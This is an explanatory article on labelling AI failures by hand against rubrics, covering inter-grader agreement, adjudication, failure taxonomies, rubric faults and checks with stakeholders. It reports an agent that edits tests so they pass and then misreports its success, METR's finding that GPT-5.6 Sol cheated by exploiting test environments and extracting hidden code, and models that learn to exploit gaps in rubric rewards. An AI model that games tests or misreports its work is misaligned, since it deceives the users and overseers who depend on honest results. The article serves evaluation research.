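# Labelling AI failures by hand against a rubric: criteria, graders, adjudication and the value of a small careful sample

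## What it means to label AI failures against a rubric

Labelling AI failures means reading a sample of an AI system's outputs and marking each one against written criteria. Developers do it to learn what goes wrong and how often, and researchers do it to compare systems or to check automatic measures. Social scientists have long coded newspaper articles and television programmes in much the same way.

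A grader is a person who applies a rubric, a set of written criteria, to an AI system's outputs. A language model that does the same job is called an automated grader. An output is one answer, one conversation or one complete run of an AI agent, a system that works through a task in many steps with software tools. The full record of an agent's run, including its messages, tool calls and results, is called a trajectory. Each criterion is usually a yes-or-no question, and a label is one grader's verdict on one criterion for one output. Three graders who each apply five criteria to 100 outputs therefore produce 1,500 labels. Much of the work focuses on failure modes, the recurring, describable ways in which a system goes wrong.

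### One output, from reading to gold label

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a function that converts dates, so that the project's tests (small programs that check the code's behaviour) pass again. The agent rewrites the function, but two tests still fail. It then edits those two tests to accept whatever the function now returns, and reports that all tests pass.

One criterion in the rubric is "Did the agent make a test pass by changing the test instead of the code?" Two graders read the trajectory separately. Grader A answers yes. Grader B answers no, because both tests the agent changed were checking for a date format the project had dropped months earlier, and a careful human programmer would have changed them too. Both graders were careful, but they interpret the criterion differently. The guidelines, which explain how to apply each criterion with examples and boundary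 rules, don't cover outdated tests.

Adjudication resolves conflicting labels into one gold label, which then serves as the reference, or records that no gold label is warranted. Here the graders discuss the case with the person responsible for the rubric and agree on a boundary rule that correcting an outdated test is acceptable if the agent tells the user. This agent did not tell the user, so the gold label is yes. The entry in the adjudication log contains both original labels, the decision, the reason and the new rule. Someone then has to recheck the outputs already labelled, because earlier verdicts may rest on the other reading.

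*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes several ways to settle disagreements between graders, including discussion, majority voting and a tie-breaker who judges independently. A vote among three graders would have produced a gold label faster, but it would not have fixed the gap in the guidelines.

The word "gold" slightly overstates the authority of the result, because people made the decision under a rule they had just written, and a stakeholder (anyone who uses, is affected by or answers for the system's outputs) might reject that rule. The programmer in this story, for example, may not want an agent to change the tests at all.

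### Failed, or failed in a particular way

This run passes the project's own tests, and a grader who asked only whether the code now works might also label it a success. Pass/fail labels give a failure rate, which is often needed to compare systems, but they are much less useful to someone who has to repair one. For example, two agents can each fail 20 tasks in 100, one because it stops early and the other because it tampers with tests, and they will need very different repairs.

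Labelling the failure mode takes more work, because the grader has to find where in the trajectory things went wrong. One output can show several failure modes, so the counts per mode may not add up to the number of failed outputs. Someone still has to decide whether an output that shows a given mode counts as a failure overall.

A preference label records only which of two answers the grader thought was better. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 computational-linguistics papers in which people judged long generated texts, and found yes-or-no judgments in 26% of them and pairwise comparisons in 22%. Comparisons are attractive because nobody has to define "better" in advance, but one answer wins even when both are dangerous or both are perfectly fine. If a grader prefers the better-written answer although it cites a source that does not exist, the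 label doesn't record the invented source.

Preferences are useful when people can recognise a quality but cannot define it. Kraus and Kroll warn against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively, because rigid rules can keep graders from using their ordinary understanding. A rubric suits failures that its writers can describe well enough for a stranger to find.

### Few labels, more care

Suppose an assistant holds 10,000 conversations a month and the rubric has 20 criteria. Labelling every conversation once on each criterion would produce 200,000 labels. At four minutes per label, this would take more than 13,000 hours. A team with 40 hours can complete 600 labels.

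It could spend them on all 20 criteria for 30 conversations, or on four criteria for 150 conversations. It could also take two criteria, 150 conversations and two graders for each. All of these are sparse labelling: the team labels few outputs, or checks few of the many possible criteria on each, in exchange for more care per label. Care here means time to read the whole output, a second independent reading and a proper look at disputes. (The arithmetic is a little too neat. Reading is usually the larger part of the cost, so a second criterion on a conversation the grader has just read comes cheaper than the first.)

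Small samples are already normal, though not necessarily because researchers wanted to label more carefully. Among the papers that reported a sample size, Mei and colleagues found a median of 170 items, with a range from 10 to 23,040, and the median number of graders was three. No paper used a power analysis, the standard calculation of how many observations a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. In their own project, Mei and colleagues had 1,891 candidate papers after filtering and a codebook with 37 questions per paper. They read fewer papers by hand than planned because the task proved difficult. A language model labelled the rest, and they report its answers only for questions on which its accuracy against human labels exceeded 75%.

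### The same runs under three labelling rules

In June 2026, a boundary rule like the one about outdated tests changed a prominent measurement by a factor of more than 20.

The measurement was the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, in the time human experts need, that an AI agent completes half the time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long experts take on each task in its suite, mostly by paying professionals to attempt it. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and the horizon is the duration at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks,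 so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than that. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of that length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

METR (2026) applied this procedure to OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating when the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR scored the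 cheating runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Every row uses the same trajectories and the same labels for which runs cheated. The rows differ only in the rule for deciding whether a run that cheated counts as a failure. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. For comparison, METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of time horizons, put its usual error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. An ordinary confidence interval around any one of these estimates would give a reader little idea of how much the rule matters.

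There is a reasonable case for each rule. Counting cheating as failure measures how much work the model does without cheating, though it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut. Counting it as success measures what the model can get past the scorer. Discarding the runs probably biases the result, because the discarded runs are not a random selection, and METR was left with no data for several informative long tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, which at six runs each is 30 runs. It also points out that an earlier measurement for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was at least 16 hours. The choice of rule therefore determines which of the two models scores higher, and by how much.

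METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores provided by OpenAI and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR writes that the review changed none of its conclusions. The figures are from June, and METR published further evaluations of public models in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

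The scores under all three rules also depend on whether cheating was labelled correctly, which the table doesn't show. METR finds suspect runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several human reviewers then decide how to re-score them. If a model cheated in a run and nobody flagged it, the run counts as a success under all three rules.

### Agreement and correctness

Grading is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result captures what it is meant to capture. It is easy to measure reliability and then assume that the grading is also valid.

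If five graders all take an agent's closing message, "all tests pass", as proof that it didn't tamper with the tests, they will clear every run. They will agree perfectly and miss every case of tampering. Adding a sixth grader with the same misunderstanding would increase confidence in the labels without catching any of these cases.

Kraus and Kroll retell a real case from a 1999 work by Potter and Levine-Donnerstein. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles sorted television shows into categories of violence and concentrated on getting their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept. The account is secondhand, but it shows how a definition can be precise enough for everyone to apply it the same way and still describe the wrong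 thing.

Automatic scoring shows the same weakness more clearly. A fixed test is highly reliable because it returns the same result on the same code every time. Yet METR reports that agents' measured performance drops substantially when the work is scored as a whole.

Disagreement between two graders puts an upper limit on their average accuracy. Suppose a yes-or-no criterion has a right answer for every output, and the graders differ on 20 outputs out of 100. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 20, so at least 20 of their 200 labels are wrong and their average accuracy is at most 90%. It could be much lower, because both may be wrong on any of the 80 outputs where they agree.

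Raw agreement has another problem, which is that some of it comes free. Two people who flagged outputs at random would still coincide fairly often. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for two graders, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of outputs on which the graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them flags. Suppose their labels on 100 outputs look like this:

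| | B flags | B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **A clears** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 80 of the 100 outputs, 20 that both flagged and 60 that both cleared, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.80. Each grader flags 30% of the outputs. If they flagged at random at that rate, we would expect both to flag 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the outputs and both to clear 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. A kappa of 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the graders achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance.

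Mei and colleagues compared their trained graders with a consensus of the two lead authors on five papers. Agreement was 81% on yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51, and 69% on single-answer multiple-choice questions, with a kappa of 0.52. Graders generally match by chance less often when they have more options, so the same raw agreement gives a higher kappa. When nearly every output is sound, chance agreement is high, and kappa can be low even though the graders rarely differ.

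Researchers often describe kappa values in words. On one common scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". These bands are only conventions, and people apply them loosely. Mei and colleagues call values of 0.46 and 0.52 "fair" in one place and values of 0.25 to 0.3 "moderate" in another. Readers learn more from the kappa value and the table of counts behind it than from the adjective.

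Gold labels also make it possible to compare each grader with the reference. Suppose adjudication of the 20 disputed outputs upholds four of the flags that only A raised and six of those that only B raised. Together with the 20 outputs that both flagged, this makes 30 failures among the 100 outputs, so the base rate (the share of outputs that truly show the failure) is 30%. Grader A flagged 24 of those 30, a sensitivity (the share of true failures a grader flags) of 80%. A also cleared 64 of the 70 sound outputs, a specificity (the share of sound outputs a grader clears) of about 91%. All of these figures assume that the graders were right wherever they agreed, which an adjudicator who opens only the disputed outputs cannot check.

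## Finding the failure modes and writing the criteria

Developers can write a question like "Did the agent make a test pass by changing the test?" only after they have seen or imagined an agent doing it. They can find such questions by reading outputs that went wrong and naming what they see, or by starting from a document that sets out how the system should behave, such as a usage policy or a product specification. Each method misses some failures that the other catches.

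### Reading failures and naming them

The reading route has a fairly standard order of work:

1. Read a batch of failed outputs from start to finish and write a free-text note on each about what went wrong, without a list of categories.
2. Put notes that describe the same problem together.
3. Merge groups that differ only in wording.
4. Write a definition for each group, with an output that belongs in it and one that nearly does.
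5. Label a new batch with these definitions, and write a note on every failure that fits none of them.
6. Revise the list and take another batch. Stop when a batch adds no new group and forces no real change to a definition.

Suppose the notes on a coding agent include "says it ran the tests, never did", "summary describes a file it never opened" and "reports success while two tests fail". In all three, the agent's report contradicts the trajectory, and an automatic comparison of the closing message with the log of tool calls might fix them all. That is a good reason to treat them as one failure mode, rather than grouping only the first and third because both mention tests. If they needed different repairs, it would make sense to keep them separate.

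It is easy to spoil the first step by writing notes such as "hallucination" or "poor reasoning", which are already categories and leave out detail needed in the later steps. "Claims the database update ran, but the command returned an error" is a better note because readers can regroup it repeatedly. It also helps to read some outputs that passed. The agent that rewrote its own tests passed them, so a reader who opened only failed runs would have missed it.

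The procedure comes from grounded theory, a research method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967). Researchers using this method derive their categories from the material, whereas in much other research the categories come from a theory the researcher already holds. Papers on AI failures often use the method's terms. Writing the free-text notes is "open coding", checking each new case against the existing groups is "constant comparison", keeping a record of ideas and borderline decisions is "memoing", and the stopping point is "saturation".

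Saturation is limited evidence that the list of failure modes is complete. If a failure mode appears in a share *p* of the outputs, the chance that it appears in none of *n* randomly chosen outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A final batch of 10 outputs has a 35% chance of containing no example of a failure that affects one output in ten, and a batch of 150 has a 22% chance of containing no example of one that affects one in a hundred. These figures assume that the reader recognises the failure when it is there.

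### MAST, a list built from trajectories

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, used this method on multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents divide up a task and send each other messages. Six experts took part, and the analysis of about 150 trajectories continued until new ones revealed no new kinds of failure. This produced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which sorts 14 failure modes into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result.

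The failure modes are specific enough to look for. In one, an agent ignores another agent's input. A grader can check for this by finding the message and reading what the recipient did next. Other modes include repeating steps, losing conversation history and failing to ask for clarification.

Cemri and colleagues then tested the definitions in three rounds of independent labelling and reached a high kappa of 0.88. By then the graders had compared their labels and worked on the definitions together, so a new team with only the written definitions would probably get a lower kappa.

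Cemri and colleagues don't claim that the list is exhaustive, and later work shows where it doesn't fit. In the systems they studied, agents shared a workspace and an orchestrator, a program that directs the agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep private records and act for different principals (the people or organisations they serve), and maps their failures onto MAST. Three MAST modes (loss of conversation history, conversation resets and repeated steps) have no counterpart there because they presuppose a shared process. Two of the paper's five modes concerning how agents find each other and delegate work, including "undiscovered capability", have no MAST equivalent.

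The mapping is approximate, as the paper acknowledges. Still, a team that used MAST unchanged on such a system would spend time on criteria that never apply and would have nowhere to record some of the failures it saw. A borrowed list is best treated as a first draft that the team takes straight to step 5.

### Starting from a policy

A team can write criteria from a policy before reading any outputs. Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant must never recommend more than the maximum dose of a medicine, must send people with chest pain to emergency services and must not reveal another customer's orders. The team could turn these rules into yes-or-no questions in an afternoon.

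This route works best for rare, serious failures. If the assistant reveals another customer's order in one conversation out of 5,000, a random sample of 150 has about a 3% chance of containing a case, so a list built only from that sample would almost certainly leave it out. Policies also help with omissions, which are hard to notice in a fluent answer. Unless a rule says the assistant should ask about other medicines, a reader may not notice that it didn't.

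A policy can't cover failures its writers didn't foresee, and its terms are often too broad to grade with. "Answers must be accurate" covers an invented source, an outdated price and an arithmetic error, which have little in common. Someone still has to read outputs to find out which failures happen.

More careful grading does not make up for a missing criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies models trained with rubric scores as their reward. When the rubric left important failure modes unspecified, graders using it preferred the trained model, but their verdicts diverged from those of judges working without it. Stronger automated graders did not prevent this. Training rewards a model for finding gaps in the rubric, so the effect is probably weaker when a team is only measuring a finished system, but the rubric still doesn't measure the failures it leaves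 out.

It therefore makes sense to take the severe, rare failures from the policy and the common, unexpected ones from reading, then ask the people affected whether the combined list contains what matters to them.

### Turning a name into a criterion

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines why leading models fail at hard agent tasks. Two graders with experience in the relevant fields independently labelled 200 trajectories for 12 failure modes. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.66 with all the modes pooled but below 0.5 for six of them, so they applied half of the criteria less consistently than the pooled figure suggests.

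One of the most common failures they found was the algorithmic bug. As a name this is clear enough, but it isn't yet a criterion, since nearly every program that gives a wrong answer has a bug in some sense. The following wording is invented, to show what a grader would need:

> **Algorithmic bug.** The agent's final code runs, but its logic gives a wrong result on an input that the task covers. The grader checks only the final code, finds an input that gives a wrong result, and traces the error to a particular step in the logic. The answer is no if the code does not run, if the agent submitted nothing, or if the only problem is a test requirement that was not in the task. A grader who answers yes quotes the line that contains the defect.

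The first sentence limits the criterion to one kind of failure. The decision procedure ensures that both graders judge the same version of the code. The exclusions assign similar failures to other categories so that, for example, a syntax error isn't also counted as an algorithmic bug.

The quotation turns an impression into a claim that a second person can check, which saves time if the label is later disputed. But a grader who strongly suspects a bug and can't locate it has to answer no, so the criterion will miss some real bugs. Sometimes the defect is a missing line, such as a check for an empty list, so the guidelines need to include an instruction to quote the place where the line should have been.

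Suppose one task asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The agent's code sorts the list and returns the element just past the halfway point. This works for lists of odd length, but for 1, 3, 5, 7 it returns 5 instead of 4. The code runs and the task covers lists of even length, so the grader answers yes and quotes the line that returns the result.

In a second task, the agent has to add a login form to a web page. The form works, but a hidden test fails because it requires an internal identifier that the instructions never mention. The third exclusion applies, so the grader answers no. Shi and colleagues found a real task with this flaw in SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems. The task's test required identifiers and log-message formats that the instructions did not specify. The researchers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidate tasks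 as broken. Without the exclusion, graders would blame agents for many of these faults, particularly on the hardest tasks.

### Yes or no, or one to five

A grader could instead rate the soundness of the agent's algorithm from 1 to 5. Such scales, often called Likert scales, can record that one answer is slightly better than another, but they leave the grader to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. If two graders give different numbers, the labels don't show what they disagreed about.

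Mallinar, Heydari and colleagues at Google compared a few broad ratings with a larger number of narrow yes-or-no questions, which they call Precise Boolean rubrics, in *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* (2025). The model answered questions about metabolic health, which includes diabetes, heart disease and obesity, and could draw on a person's own health data. A rating for how well an answer is tailored to the person might become separate questions about whether it took account of their blood glucose, weight and exercise.

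A long list of questions takes time, and many won't apply to a given answer. A question about blood glucose is little use if the person asked how to sleep better. The study also tested an adaptive version, which drops irrelevant questions before grading. With it, both experts and non-experts agreed more than they did with Likert scales, and grading took about half as long.

The filter needs checking too. If it drops a question that applies, no grader sees that question, so the error will never show up as a disagreement between graders.

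The study also tested answers the model wrote without some of the person's health data. These answers should be less well tailored, so a good rubric should score them lower. The yes-or-no rubrics showed the difference more clearly than the scales did. This test is useful because the researchers know in advance which answers should be worse, so they don't need gold labels. But it covers only one way an answer can get worse, and the yes-or-no questions may happen to suit that one well.

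Some caution is also needed in comparing agreement on a total score with agreement on a single rating, because adding up answers raises agreement by itself. If two graders' scores on one question have a correlation of *r*, the correlation between their totals over *k* similar questions is given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If two graders' answers to each of ten questions have a correlation of only 0.3, their totals will have a correlation of 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81. This assumes that the questions measure the same quality and that the graders' errors are independent. Averaging several ratings on a scale could give a similar benefit, so a high correlation between totals does not show that each question is well written.

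Narrow questions can also fail to capture the overall judgement. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of faults in rubrics, gives the example of a memo that has to recommend whether to freeze a project. The rubric awards five points for the correct filename, five for reporting a certain figure, five for clear headings and one for the right recommendation. A memo with the wrong recommendation can still score 15 out of 16, or 94%. Better weights would help here, but weights cannot account for a problem that none of the questions mentions.

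Broad questions also have drawbacks. In the reward-hacking experiments, weak automated graders often gave credit to answers that met only part of a compound criterion, and the models in training learned to exploit this. One workable compromise is to keep the narrow questions and add a broad one at the end, such as "Would you accept this answer?" When an output passes every narrow question but fails the broad one, the grader writes a free-text note, which may lead to a new criterion.

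### Eight faults in the rubric itself

Qi and colleagues applied grounded theory to rubrics instead of AI outputs. They took 85 rubrics from five collections, two written by people and three generated by language models. Three experts annotated each rubric, making 255 annotations. In the first round, the experts wrote free-text critiques, and GPT-5.2 drafted a list of faults from them. The experts revised the list over further rounds until they agreed that no new faults were appearing.

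The eight faults are below. The examples come from the definitions by Qi and colleagues, except the one for "low signal", which is invented.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | A vague term has no explanation | Ten points if a summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed" | 0.59 |
| Non-atomic | One item bundles several requirements | Ten points for a summary that is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging | 0.54 |
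| Ungrounded | The grader has nothing to check a fact against | "Totals are correct" for 30 invoices, with no list of totals | 0.73 |
| Misaligned or rigid | The rubric grades the wrong thing or is needlessly strict | A haiku about winter must include five academic citations | 0.57 |
| Missing criteria | No item covers something the task requires | The task asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar | 0.69 |
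| Hackable | Padding can earn full marks | Points for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not | 0.74 |
| Low signal | Good and bad answers score about the same | A coding rubric asks only whether the answer contains code and is in English | 0.86 |
| Redundant | Several items reward the same thing | Separate points for clear writing, clarity of prose and text that is easy to understand | 0.70 |

The definitions follow much the same pattern as the algorithmic-bug criterion. "Ungrounded", for example, applies when a check is possible in principle but the rubric doesn't supply what the grader needs, such as an answer key, a tolerance, a source or a limit on how much to verify. It excludes vague wording, which counts as "subjective", and unstated requirements, which count as "missing criteria". "Totals are correct" is a clear, stated requirement, but it is ungrounded because the grader has no correct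 totals to check against. Attaching the 30 correct totals fixes it.

Qi and colleagues asked language models to apply these definitions and quote the rubric as evidence of each fault. This works well for a vague word or a bundled item, but a missing criterion leaves nothing to quote, so it would be better to ask which part of the task no criterion covers.

*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies the same list to medical benchmarks, separates faults in a single criterion from faults in a whole rubric. A reviewer checking a draft can find subjective, non-atomic and ungrounded criteria by reading them one at a time, but has to compare the full rubric with the task to find missing criteria, redundancy, low signal and openness to padding.

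The experts agreed on 87% of pairwise comparisons, and Qi and colleagues report a mean kappa of 0.64. The eight values in the table average 0.68, and the paper does not explain the difference. Qi and colleagues measured agreement in a final round, and the last round of development contained ten rubrics. Ten rubrics and three experts give 30 pairwise comparisons for each fault. If one expert departs from an otherwise unanimous verdict on one rubric, two of those comparisons become disagreements, and agreement on that fault falls by almost seven percentage points. The ranking of faults by kappa is therefore not very reliable.

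It is also unclear how much harm the faults do. Qi and colleagues found that rubrics had an average of 3.66 faults when an automated grader using them contradicted a human preference, and 3.15 when it matched. The correlation was only 0.16. This is some evidence that the faults matter, but a raw count of them is a weak predictor of how well a particular rubric will work, since one missing criterion may do more damage than three redundant ones.

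People and language models tended to make different mistakes when writing rubrics. Qi and colleagues found subjective wording in 87% of the generated rubrics and 53% of the human-written ones, but 63% of the human-written rubrics were misaligned or rigid, against 20% of the generated ones. These percentages are rough, since they are consistent with samples of only 30 generated and 19 human-written rubrics. The human-written rubrics also came from only two collections. Rubrics in one of these averaged more than 1,000 words, compared with roughly 70 to 145 in the study's other four collections, so some of the difference may come from length or subject.

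A language model can check a draft for these faults, but the reported scores need careful reading. The usual measure is F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of faults found. For subjective wording, single runs of two models scored 0.86 and 0.91, but a program that flagged every rubric would have scored about 0.84, because 35 of the 48 rubrics in one analysis of the test set had this fault. Both models scored zero on hackable rubrics, though there were only four. A person who tries to earn full marks with a bad answer is probably still the better test for that fault.

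Another version of RIFT, based on the same 85 rubrics, lists nine faults, so reaching saturation did not make the list final. This version separates "misaligned" from "rigid", drops "low signal" and adds "miscalibrated weighting", the fault that let the memo with the wrong recommendation score 94%.

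## Checking the criteria against the people they are meant to serve

Criteria drawn from a policy and from reading failures can still leave out something users care about. In an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but doesn't mention the application deadline. One reviewer accepts the answer because the eligibility rules are right, while another rejects it because a citizen who followed it would apply too late. Under a rubric that covers only accuracy, the omission wouldn't count as a failure.

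People who have applied for such schemes would probably notice the omission quickly, so it makes sense to ask them before showing them the rubric.

### A check on 60 answers

The check compares two independent sets of verdicts on the same outputs:

1. Take a small set of outputs that nobody used when writing the rubric.
2. Ask stakeholders to accept or reject each one and say why in their own words, without seeing the rubric.
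3. Have graders apply the rubric to the same outputs, without seeing the stakeholders' verdicts.
4. Compare the verdicts and read the reasons wherever they differ.
5. Turn the objections that the rubric missed into candidate criteria.
6. Repeat the comparison with the revised rubric on fresh outputs.

Stakeholders who have read the rubric are likely to look for the items on it and miss the omissions the team wants to find. As with free-text notes on failures, a specific reason such as "I would have missed the closing date" is far more useful than "unhelpful".

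Suppose people who have applied for government schemes judge 60 of the chatbot's answers. (All the figures in this example are invented.) They reject 20, and graders using the rubric reject 18:

| | Rubric rejects | Rubric accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applicants reject** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Applicants accept** | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| **Total** | 18 | 42 | 60 |

The rubric catches only 12 of the 20 answers that applicants reject, or 60%, and Cohen's kappa between the two sets of verdicts is 0.46. A team that compared only the failure rates would conclude that the rubric works well, because the rates are close, at 33% and 30%.

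Five of the eight missed answers leave out the deadline. Of the other three, one gives a telephone number without saying that the line is open only on weekday mornings, and one uses legal terms that the applicant couldn't follow. In the third, the applicant objects to the scheme rather than the answer, because they think the income limit is unfair. The team writes a criterion for the deadline and keeps notes on the telephone number and the legal terms in case similar objections turn up.

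Not every criterion behind the six answers that only the rubric rejects should be deleted. Suppose four of them state an outdated income limit. Applicants can't tell that the limit is outdated, so the criterion should stay. The other two leave out the scheme's full legal title, and no applicant minded. That criterion may be an example of the needless strictness that Qi and colleagues list among rubric faults.

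The new criterion is "If the scheme has a closing date, does the answer state it?" Without the opening condition, graders would also reject answers about schemes that are open all year. With the new criterion, the rubric catches 17 of the 20 rejected answers instead of 12, an apparent rise from 60% to 85%. However, the team wrote the criterion to cover the five additional answers, so the 85% is very weak evidence of how many objections the rubric will miss next month.

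The team therefore repeats the check on 60 new answers, of which applicants reject 21. The original criteria catch 12 of these and the deadline criterion catches three more, for a total of 15 of 21 (71%). Because graders label each criterion separately, the team can compare the old and new rubrics on the same answers. The three extra catches are fair evidence for the new criterion, as long as nobody rewrites it after seeing them. With only 21 rejected answers, a 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 50% to 86%, so the team still can't tell how good the rubric is overall. It can start another round by looking at the six rejected answers that the rubric missed.

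### Using experts' own work as the reference

Another way to check a rubric is to apply it to experts' own work. If that work scores low, either the experts did badly or the rubric measures the wrong thing.

Researchers at Meta built a training method on this idea. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way to improve the text that models write, and *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (Novaknown, 2026) describes the first results, which Meta published in a September blog post. The researchers removed one section, such as the introduction, from a published computer-science paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Language models acting as judges preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which one judged. When GPT-5.6 generated a rubric for the task, the replacement scored higher every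 time.

These rubrics tended to reward breadth and fluency and to penalise authors for things they had left out on purpose. The chatbot's omission was the failure, but omissions here were often good judgement, so a grader needs to know what the text is for to tell the difference.

The researchers then revised the instructions for generating rubrics until the experts' sections scored higher than the model's. They used 52 sections from 13 papers, eight for making the revisions and five held out for validation. Over seven rounds, the gap on the held-out papers (the human score minus the model's score) moved from −4.2 to +2.76, turning positive in the fourth round. This is better evidence than the chatbot's rise from 12 to 17, because the improvement carried over to papers that had not been used to make the changes. But five papers is a small sample, and if the researchers used the held-out scores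 to decide when to stop, those papers were no longer a fully independent test.

The method also assumes that the expert's version is better. This is usually reasonable, but some published introductions are poor. A rubric revised until the expert's version always scores higher could reward superficial signs of human authorship.

The human check on the final result consisted of 38 judgements. In blind comparisons on their own papers, the researchers preferred the model trained with the rubrics over the same model before training, by 16 to 2. For stories, readers preferred it by 19 to 1. Although the samples are small, a result at least as favourable as 16 to 2 would occur less than once in a thousand tries if the two models were equally good and the judgements independent.

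The bigger problem is that the judges' comparisons show only that training improved the model. Establishing that the rubrics rank texts as an expert would requires blind expert rankings of texts of varied quality, including some written by people. In the paper comparisons, the judges had also developed the method themselves, although they were well placed to judge the content because they had written the papers. Meta's researchers acknowledge that the rubrics may still be biased towards their model.

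*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) comes closer to the missing comparison. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues interviewed experts in language technology, writing and philosophy to work out what people mean when they call AI-generated text "slop", then compared the resulting criteria with annotators' overall yes-or-no verdicts. The verdicts were somewhat subjective but correlated with qualities such as coherence and relevance, so the criteria captured at least part of what the annotators objected to.

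### A pass mark taken from physicians

Stakeholders in the chatbot example gave one verdict per answer, while graders using a rubric give one per criterion, so someone has to decide how many criteria an acceptable answer must meet. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) based that decision on physicians' own answers.

Their benchmark contains 2,500 medical cases in Chinese, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and an independent group of physicians graded them. On average, the answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, so Zheng and colleagues set the threshold at 10. Below it an answer receives no credit, and above it credit rises in equal steps:

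credit = max(0, s − 9) / 21

Here *s* is the number of criteria the answer meets. Meeting 10 criteria earns about 5% of the available credit, 20 earns 52% and 30 earns all of it. The rule stops a model from getting a respectable average by meeting a few easy criteria in every case.

The physicians scored surprisingly low. Their median was nine, so at least half of their answers would receive no credit under the rule. In a separate comparison on 250 cases, two groups of physicians judged that the answers of 11 models met 51% and 54% of the criteria, compared with 34% for the physicians' answers. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the cases were different, but the gap is large.

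The models may really have given better answers. The physicians may also have written briefly because they were busy, or the 30 criteria may cover more than a good answer needs. Meta's researchers treated a rubric as faulty if it scored experts below models, whereas Zheng and colleagues kept their rubrics and used the experts' scores to set the pass mark, which they describe as a reference point for coverage and not a standard of clinical safety. A blind overall verdict from other physicians on the same 285 answers would help settle this. If they accepted most of the answers that met fewer than 10 criteria, the rubric would be too demanding.

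An unweighted count can also hide one decisive error, as with the memo that scored 94% despite its wrong recommendation. Zheng and colleagues leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work. Until a rubric has them, it is safer to fail any answer that misses one of a few chosen criteria than to rely on the total.

### Local readers and separate panels

Even when the criteria are right, people can read them differently depending on what they know. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) studied answers that five language models and local clinicians had written to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Six other Rwandan clinicians graded 524 question-and-answer pairs on 11 criteria, using scales from 1 to 5. The researchers had adapted the criteria from an existing medical framework in consultation with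 Rwandan experts.

The clinicians worked in two groups, each with two graders and a supervisor. The graders scored the answers alone, then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. Williams and colleagues compared the resulting consensus with the scores of five automated graders. They counted an automated grader as equivalent on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians'. The best one, Claude-4.1-Opus, was equivalent on four of the 11 criteria.

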